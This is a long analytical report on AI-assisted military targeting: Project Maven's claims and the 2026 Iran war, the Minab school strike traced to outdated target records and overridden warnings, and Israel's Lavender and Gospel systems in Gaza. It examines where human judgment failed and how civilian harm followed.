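Maven's best-known staffing claim, that about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the 2,000-person cell of 2003, rests on Probasco's study alone. Later reports that repeat it, including CSIS's, add no new measurement. She did not publish the performance measure behind the comparison. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was training in an exercise series that ended in live fire at practice targets, which civilians could not have moved into since the last photograph.

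At a conference in May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, said one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. Breaking Defense also quotes him on the Army's hope of making 1,000 good decisions an hour. His wording closely follows Probasco's from the year before, so he is probably repeating the same ambition, not providing a second source for it. Neither reports that any unit has reached that rate.

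At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people would have 72 person-seconds for each decision, shared among everyone who handles the target. If an analyst, a weaponeer, a damage estimator and a lawyer all looked at it, they would get 18 seconds each, leaving none for the commander. This calculation combines an exercise result with an aspiration, and no source describes a cell of 20 working at that rate. It is still useful as a limit. A force that reached both figures could check labels, but nobody in it could make a phone call about more than a handful of targets.

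Some intelligence now reaches commanders without any human review. In June 2025 Breaking Defense reported that NGA had begun to issue products with a standard label stating that they were entirely machine-generated. Whitworth said that "no human hands" are involved in producing or distributing them, and that they circulate at the highest levels of the US government. The label helps because readers who know that nobody has checked a report can ask someone to check it. But it must stay attached when the report's contents are copied into other products or onto a shared map, where an unchecked detection may look much like one that an analyst has examined closely.

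### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 air war with Iran. It calls this ten times what was possible before, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures work out to about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of about one every four minutes over the campaign, both far below 1,000 an hour.

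The war also involved far more than 20 people. Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts in 2024, about 2,500 of them belonging to regular users, according to a senior officer's conference remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2024). If 500 people each worked on targets for 12 hours during the first day, they would have spent six person-hours per target, 300 times the figure for the imaginary cell of 20. The real number of people is not public, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense examples of what Maven did in the campaign.

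Six hours of work could still fail to include a check that the intelligence was current. Staff must have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, as forces do for any planned attack, so some of that work would have been months or years old by the time aircraft took off. Whether anyone rechecked the file would then matter more than a shortage of seconds at the end. On that first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence.

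Staff also relied on language models in Maven, powered by Anthropic's Claude, to search intelligence reports and draft summaries and possible courses of action. At one point in the campaign, daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. CSIS extended a growth rate claimed by Palantir to estimate that Maven had roughly 80,000 users by 2026. That would average 250,000 tokens per user per day, which Breaking Defense gives as the most that a heavy civilian user uses. Nobody reads that much between missions, so however use was distributed, staff were working from summaries of documents they had not opened.

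Stanley said in September that the war had shown the Pentagon that it needed to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). His office is adding supply, readiness and budget data to Maven. A commander who can see that a strike will use one of the last 40 missiles of its type has a better reason to question whether the target justifies using it.

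On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes his memo on the stable funding this would bring. The memo gave Stanley's office 30 days to take over the system. NGA's Maven work had become a programme of record earlier, so some reports date the change to 2024. The Pentagon has since asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the Maven Smart System and a related network for coordinating fires. By September all the combatant commands were using Maven for intelligence and operations. The Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

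### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

The only published attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival concerns Somalia. According to Manson, the system reached the US special forces base at Baledogle in December 2017. Its models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, compares the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after.

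Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 strikes in the earlier period, which killed at least 25 civilians, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the later period. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The higher toll per strike is less certain. Only about nine of the 64 strikes, or one in seven, were harmful, so the change in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance.

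The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. A strike-cell analyst whose account appears in Rainforest Journalism Fund material said that strikes usually had to meet five conditions, or "wickets", in Afghanistan and fewer in Africa, but that he never worked out what the conditions were in Somalia.

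The nine-month gap makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the "before" period covers some 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones. A better test would compare only the months after the rules changed, with and without Maven, but it would leave few strikes to count. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he concludes that establishing AI's role in civilian harm across many cases is "nigh impossible". Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider investigation in which Arab journalists used Airwars data on 884 operations and linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorising strikes. Loosened rules are more likely than Maven to be the main cause in Somalia as well. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes. Even if it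 made no individual strike less accurate, more strikes under permissive rules would kill more civilians.

### Claims that Maven makes strikes more precise

Palantir told Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war and prepares the US military to win in a "responsible, precise" way. CSIS judges that Maven speeds up targeting decisions without losing rigour or judgment, but offers no measure of either. Stanley made a more modest claim in May, saying that humans working alone make mistakes, as do machines, and that he wanted a team in which each would catch the other's errors.

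The strongest evidence for the optimists is the 18th Airborne Corps test, in which analysts were better at finding objects in images with software than without it. If that result holds in war, fewer trucks should be mistaken for launchers, and fewer civilians killed as a result. But better detection would not have helped in the truck case, where the crew correctly identified a truck and a warehouse and nobody asked who was using the building.

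The Somali figures show no sign of the gains that Palantir claims, but they are not evidence that Maven did harm either. The Pentagon could narrow the dispute by publishing, even years later, which strikes used Maven's detections and what its own reviews found about civilian deaths. Until it does, the claim of greater precision rests on a test of image searching and on statements from Palantir, which sells the system, and the Pentagon, which buys it.

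### Which of the five judgments stay with people

Maven has taken over most of the work of deciding whether several reports concern the same object. It combines the feeds on one map, and Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An analyst can still confirm that the box contains a truck, but to check that it is the truck from the depot, she would have to go back to the separate reports, which is the work Maven is meant to save her.

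Judging whether a record is still true is the task most likely to be no one's responsibility. The capabilities in Palantir's documents include target management, planning and detection. They may also include a routine for rechecking old entries, but no public description mentions one. A model that identifies buildings by their appearance will keep labeling a former barracks as a barracks for as long as the roof looks the same. Before Maven, no one had sole charge of noticing such changes either, but the people copying the data might have noticed them, and Maven has made that job unnecessary.

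People still decide whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. Stanley says that a human will always supply context and "legal intent". A speaker in The Cipher Brief, discussing intelligence agencies' use of AI, called telling combatants from non-combatants a prerogative of commanders, and added that humans train the machine to do it properly. Some of the judgment has therefore moved to the people who label training images long before an attack. The commander who approves the strike judges a target that the system has already classified based on those labels.

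Maven should make it easier to judge whether an attack is still worth making, because it can show strike results, and soon munitions stocks, beside the target list. The decision remains a human one if the staff take the time to look. The recommendation program does not make that judgment, because it ranks ways to attack a target that somebody has already selected.

In the case of the truck beside the warehouse, Maven could have shown the commander within seconds that a relief agency had moved in, if the civil affairs officer had entered that information. She would have needed an account, permission to see the target and a place to write it. She would also have needed a reason to look at that street that afternoon. A telephone call might have given her one, but the software replaces such calls.

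## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, early in the US and Israeli air war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. American target records still described it as military, though a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years.

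Outsiders can check a good deal about the building and the weapon, but almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

### The strike and the death toll

Footage that CNN traced to a nearby building site shows a missile hitting the Guard's base while smoke rises from the direction of the school. Experts thought the missile was a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel owns, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL. The footage does not show the missile that hit the school, but The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump had suggested that Iran might have done it, and by late September the United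 States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

The time of the strike is less certain. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives 9.45 local time for the start of the bombing and 10.45 for the strike on the school, citing the provincial governor for the second time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a father who had come to collect his two sons told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11.20, before the explosion. A local media organisation with government ties was present when he spoke. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, which would fit both times. However, a munitions consultant quoted in Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S.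 struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought the explosions were simultaneous or nearly so. Nobody has publicly settled whether there was a 40-minute gap, but if there was, someone watching the site might have seen children there before the second strike.

Death tolls differ, partly because Iranian state media have used the figure 168 in two ways. In March they reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, 182 people in all. In November the state channel Press TV gave 168 as the total, including 123 children, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175 dead, 26 of them women teachers. Straight Arrow News cites an Amnesty count of 156 dead, including 120 children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’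 that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

In March, Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any death toll. Amnesty and UN investigators have since given their own figures, and the safest estimate is probably more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

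Zand also said that the school served the children of the Guard's naval personnel and its location showed how Iran uses civilians as shields. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools, but his office gave no details when the Post asked. Neither claim would make this building a lawful target, since a school does not lose its protection by standing next to a base. Iran also has duties, and Amnesty has called on it to move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

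### How a school stayed on a target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the Guard's base in one compound. Between mid-2015 and early 2016, builders walled off the school and gave it its own entrances, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and rows marked on the ground for assembly. In December 2025, dozens of people were apparently playing in the yard.

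The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one organisation is responsible for keeping its entry up to date. For the Minab site, this was probably either DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the campaign. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed DIA analysts.

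The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. DIA is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which should automate much of that work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the replacement is years behind schedule and that congressional auditors criticised the system's long-standing defects in 2020. According to Straight Arrow News, the old intelligence behind the opening strikes came from both databases. MARS could make updates faster, but copying an entry into it from MIDB does not make the information any newer.

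In 2019 an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the Minab site and wrote remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database, and the remarks never reached commanders, according to Bloomberg's sources in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the same building several times in later years, but none updated the database. The sources said only that the remarks concerned changes at the site, although according to some headlines the analyst identified a school.

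Reports also differ on how the outdated entry identified the site. Bloomberg's sources said it was listed as a naval facility, while one of the Post's sources said a factory. Another Post source knew of an arms depot in the same area and was unsure whether officers had confused the two.

CNN's sources said the intelligence was more than ten years old, while The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 would have shown the wall, the separate entrance and the pitch. If the seven-year figure is right, the image staff relied on already contradicted the building's label, and a newer one would have helped only if someone had looked at it closely.

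### The warnings that commanders passed over

The targeting system had a safeguard against old entries. In July CNN reported that records of some Iranian targets carried warnings that the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying CNN's report, adds that a senior officer had to approve such a target before staff could add it to the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had gone ahead despite the warnings. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" and said the decision had contributed directly to the school strike.

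This account comes from one news organisation and a few unnamed people, and US officials have neither confirmed nor denied it. Three-star commanders usually approve targets, according to the Post, but nobody has said publicly who approved this one.

If CNN's sources are right, the officer who approved the entry knew that the record was old, but may not have known anything else against the target. A warning about age shows that nobody has checked a record lately, which is much weaker evidence than a note that the site has changed. Aydogan (2026), also citing CNN, reports that much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so similar warnings were probably common. An officer who saw many of them could not tell from the warnings alone which target was a school. The officer would then be deciding whether to accept old records in general, and the pressure to produce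 a list encourages accepting them.

Analysts were meanwhile rushing to update thousands of entries, starting with what officials called top-tier targets. These were mostly mobile targets and sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and officials expected to hit them first. CNN's sources said staff had updated most of those records before the bombing began. Fixed sites such as the one at Minab had lower priority, and many went unchecked.

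Staff ranked targets by the danger to their own side, with good reason, since launchers move and their crews can fire on American troops. A ranking by danger to civilians would have put buildings with old records near the top, particularly those in or beside towns. The other reason for the order was that top-tier targets would be struck first in the campaign, but the unchecked building at Minab was hit within the first two hours. A building also takes less effort to recheck than a launcher, and one careful check in January would probably still have been valid on 28 February.

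### What Maven did

People involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the Minab site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and that the system recommended it for the first day. On that account, the software helped to rank the building but did not misidentify it, as people had classified the site as military years earlier. A former senior defence official warned the Post against concluding too quickly that Maven or generative AI was involved. The United States had been preparing plans against Iran for decades, and the official would have been surprised if the building had not already been on a list.

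The reports also differ on where the coordinates came from. The Post says that Maven issued precise coordinates for targets during the planning. The New York Times reports that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for this strike from outdated DIA data. Both could be true if the officers did that inside Maven. The missiles seem to have hit the building the officers aimed them at, so more precision would not have saved anyone.

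The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, the language model in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but no official has publicly connected Claude with the Minab entry.

Bloomberg's sources criticise how people used the software more than the software itself. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it is not clear why. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding defects in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often understand a tool differently from what the contract says. The staff's reliance on a check that the software may never have made resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough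 checking.

This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which warnings did exist. Senior officers may have seen the warnings in one system while staff working in Maven saw an entry without a warning and assumed it was sound. No public account says which screens showed the warnings. This would be among the most useful findings for the Pentagon to release from its inquiry, because the remedy depends on it. A better display would help staff who never saw a warning, but it would make little difference to officers who saw one and approved the target anyway.

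### Old records, speed and missing staff

Old records kept by people are the best-supported explanation. Every detailed account of the inquiry includes them, and satellite images confirm that the classification was wrong. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. But old records alone do not explain why officers approved an entry that carried a warning about its age.

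According to Bloomberg's sources, the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault cut the time for finalising targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, including checking how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this in minutes. People chose the pace, but Maven let them do so without more staff. With the older methods, the same demand would probably have led to a shorter list or a later start.

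US forces also struck unusually fast on the first day. They had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, averaging roughly 400 a day after that first day, less than half the opening rate. Commanders could have left unchecked buildings until the second week, by which time analysts might have reviewed them. Waiting would have conflicted with the plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, in which the Guard's navy was a high priority because it can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. But that plan is a better reason to hit the navy's boats and missiles at once than to hit a building that nobody had checked for years.

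Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff are the hardest explanation for the strike to test. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that put them at less risk. About 200 people once did this work. A ProPublica investigation carried by Defense One (2026) reports that Hegseth offered commanders three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the first. Central Command pressed to keep its full team. Bloomberg's sources say the Pentagon eventually cut about 90% of the staff, and that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a handful of posts there for the Iran campaign.

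No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to keep the teams out of planning, so a full team might not have seen the site either. The review was not compulsory, though it had become routine. As a rough illustration of the cuts' effect, if each of 1,000 targets needed an hour's review, ten people could finish in 100 hours each, which is possible before a planned war. One person would need 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks. Nobody knows whether a reviewer would have doubted this entry, but someone whose job was to ask who lives and works around a target would have been more likely to than someone checking whether it fitted the operation's aims.

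The explanations depend on each other. The old record made the error possible, the hurry led officers to accept it, and the teams most likely to question it were small and outside the process. The evidence about the record is the strongest, while the evidence about the warnings most directly shows a decision. For the staff cuts, the sources can show that a check was missing, but not that it would have worked.

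### The Pentagon inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover what a weapon hit and what it damaged. Those stages indicated that the United States was responsible. Analysts, usually from DIA, normally carry out a third stage that reviews all the imagery and intelligence. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen found that nobody had ordered it. One of his sources said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said instead that the separate Pentagon investigation superseded the third stage because an independent body had to do the work.

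Hegseth had announced that investigation in March, under a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted the findings to the command in April, and they stayed there. The official said the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. Some two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. When Bloomberg published its investigation in September, officials said the Pentagon's report had been all but complete for months, but a spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

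Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with the people involved to a handful of officers, while other commanders who might have learned from the interviews were still launching strikes on Iran. On this account, the assessment only partly informed the next round of targeting. The military had also stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm, according to an inspector general's report described by The Intercept (2026). The database could have helped check reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, which the commander of the war had said he had no means to corroborate.

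In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target, a phrase close to the wording of Article 57, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. In November Iran's vice president for legal affairs said that Iran was bringing cases in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court.

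### Which judgments failed, and whether time would have helped

People most clearly failed to judge whether the record was still accurate. Reviewers left the entry unchanged for years, and then, if CNN is right, a commander accepted it despite a warning. People also failed to match the entry with the 2019 remarks about the same building, which were in a separate tool.

Whether the building was a lawful target, given everything known, depended on both. The lawyers may have applied the law correctly to a naval facility that no longer existed. The forecast of civilian harm is not public, but if it counted the building as military, it probably left out the pupils inside. The war was only an hour or two old, so the question of whether the attack was still worth making after earlier strikes hardly arose.

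A slower chain would not necessarily have caught the error. Staff had years of peacetime to correct the entry and reviewed the building several times without doing so, but those reviewers were not deciding whether to attack it. A rule requiring an analyst to look at a current image before anyone could put a flagged building on a strike list would have added a check when that decision was being made. Evidence of the school was easy to find, since commercial satellites had photographed the pitch and the school had a website.

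Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Some targeting experts would also like software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Both ideas are sensible, and a warning that a map shows a school at the target's coordinates would be much harder to ignore than a warning that a record is old. But the commanders in CNN's account already had warnings and could override them. A commander in a hurry can override the new ones in the same way unless someone has to resolve each flag before the target can go forward.

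## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

In Gaza in late 2023, according to Israeli soldiers who took part, officers used software that proposed thousands of buildings and people to attack, so a rule that someone set once could determine the outcome of thousands of cases. The Minab strike, by contrast, began with one old record about one building. The war in Gaza followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, in which gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages.

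Nearly all public detail about these systems comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously to journalists. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call published the two main investigations. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts and noted that +972 had shared them with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them. The best outside check is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It supports some of Abraham's claims better than others.

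### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends particular buildings to bomb. According to Kingsley, it can cross-reference phone conversations, satellite images and phone signals. In November 2023 +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* reported that the recommended buildings included the homes of suspected low-ranking members of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software therefore does the find step and much of the work of nominating targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based target division produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. One member of the division said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated.

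Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the Israeli military attacked 100 to 200 targets a day for a few weeks at most before the air force ran out of targets of military value. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Running out of targets was a crude limit on a bombing campaign, but it gave commanders an occasion to ask what more bombing would achieve.

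Lavender, which marks people, draws on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to Abraham's sources. Its developers trained it on the records of known operatives to detect the same characteristics in other people. In a 2021 book about a similar machine, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave examples such as changing phones often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Lavender does the part of the fix step in which analysts used to establish who someone was.

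Officers load names into a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which tracks the phones of thousands of people at once and alerts a targeting officer when one of them seems to have entered his family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. In the part of Abraham's article reprinted by Green Social Thought, an officer recalls a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after the man had moved out with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley describes a similar case, in which a seven-hour gap led to the deaths of two women while the target, a money changer, survived elsewhere.

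Before this war, an officer who wanted to kill a man at home had to collect evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find his address and contact details, and know when he was home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the army made every member of the armed wing a target regardless of rank, and the old process could not handle tens of thousands of people.

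### What an officer checked in 20 seconds

About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources say, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that the software had probably made a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The forecast of civilian harm still came after this step.

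This check could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. A militant would give his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, and the air force would bomb the new owner at home with his family. Officers in some units told Kingsley that they used a stricter test, confirming someone as a militant only after hearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. That takes an Arabic speaker and more time, but it tests whether the man on the phone is a fighter.

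At 20 seconds each, ten officers on 12-hour shifts could review 37,000 names, the most that Lavender reportedly marked, in under two days. At an hour each, the work would take more than ten months. One intelligence source defended the short review by saying that nobody has time in war to build a case against every junior fighter. B. argued instead that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a good reason not to let angry soldiers draw up the list, but a weaker reason to cut the review, because a reviewer who can only reject names cannot add anyone out of revenge.

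### What the accuracy sample could show

The army justified relying on Lavender by having intelligence staff check several hundred of its targets by hand, which found it 90% accurate in identifying people affiliated with Hamas. A random sample of that size gives a reasonable estimate of a list's accuracy. If the sample had 300 names, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so a list of 37,000 would contain between about 2,400 and 5,000 people whom the software had marked wrongly. On this account, commanders knew roughly how large the error was and accepted it. Seeing a system get most cases right also encourages automation bias, and B. said officers dropped their early checks for that reason.

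The 90% accuracy figure measured affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, so a person could be affiliated without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team's examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The sample also could not show who would be carrying a phone a month later, or whether a man would be at home when the bomb fell.

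Israel's estimate of Hamas's strength, which +972 Magazine reports as about 30,000 members, is another reason for doubt. Even if Lavender's list of 37,000 people included all of them, it could not have been more than about 81% accurate, unless members of Islamic Jihad made up much of the difference.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after such a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources say the army dropped these checks for junior targets to save time. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count dead civilians. Assessment, the last link of the chain, was therefore largely missing for these strikes, and commanders could not learn from them whether the 90% figure still held.

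### Decisions made before anyone saw a name

Someone must choose the score above which a person becomes a target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described ranking the results and then setting the threshold for attack. According to B., officers lowered the threshold on days when they had too few targets. When they defined an operative more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

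Lowering the threshold also makes the sample out of date. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20,000 people score above the original threshold and one in ten is a mistake. A commander then lowers the threshold, which adds 17,000 people. Three in ten of these are mistakes, since lower scores mean weaker evidence. The list now has 37,000 names and 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of about 19%. The officer who reviews one of those names hears a man's voice, as he would have before the change, and cannot tell that the error rate has risen. The commander lowered the threshold without looking at any of the added names.

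Officers lowered the threshold because their superiors wanted more targets. The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers told Kingsley that superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number of targets each day. The same pressure affected the home-tracking tool. One officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tool on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that senior officers did not make such decisions.

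The army also set in advance how many civilians an attack could kill. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, according to Kingsley, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians per strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They had sometimes accepted up to five deaths and rarely ten or more. Abraham's sources put the limit for junior targets at 15 or 20 and say it fell to five after a week and then rose again. Both investigations report a few strikes on battalion and brigade commanders in which the army knowingly put more than 100 civilians at risk. Kingsley adds that senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, had to approve these strikes.

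An officer whom Abraham calls A. said the limit worked as permission, and other sources said nobody weighed the value of killing a particular junior fighter against the harm to the people in his house. Article 57 requires that comparison, but an allowance by rank replaces it with a number chosen before anyone knows which house is involved.

An allowance of 20 civilians for each of 37,000 people comes to 740,000 civilians, almost a third of Gaza's population. This is not a forecast, since the army never struck many of those people and most homes would have held fewer civilians. But an officer who approved one strike within the limit had no reason to calculate the total. The only reported rule that dealt with a total came on the night of 8 October, when the high command capped the number of civilians whom all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. Twenty-five strikes at the full allowance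 would have reached that cap. The high command removed it two days later. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read the cap as a quota to fill.

The allowances also depended on an estimate of who was at home. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. This missed families who had moved in with relatives. On 16 November 2023 the air force struck a house on the edge of Gaza City in an attack the military said was aimed at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, but 52 people were inside, and two surviving brothers told the Times that at least 42 died. If the phone data had shown a tenth of the neighbourhood's people remaining, the formula would have given 1.6 people for that house,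 so even a stricter allowance of five would not have stopped the strike. Someone looking at the house might have stopped it, and air force analysts were urging colleagues that month to use drones to check for civilians.

Some of the harm did not depend on new software. In 2014 the military phoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, and dropped a small warning projectile on the house before targeting him, and nobody died. Three days after the order of 7 October 2023 made such warnings optional, it struck him without one and killed 20 members of his extended family. The army had known who he was for at least nine years, so it did not need a software-generated score to identify him. A later +972 Magazine analysis similarly argues that people still set the policy that the systems are used to carry out.

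### Israel's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that they use no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike. The IDF rejected any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. They added that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, which A. also accepted. UPI (2024) reports that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information.

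Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, give a fuller version of this defence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) summarises their view that the tools do only very preliminary work, and that senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then review the recommendations in a "target room". If every target went through this review, a high error rate in the software would matter much less.

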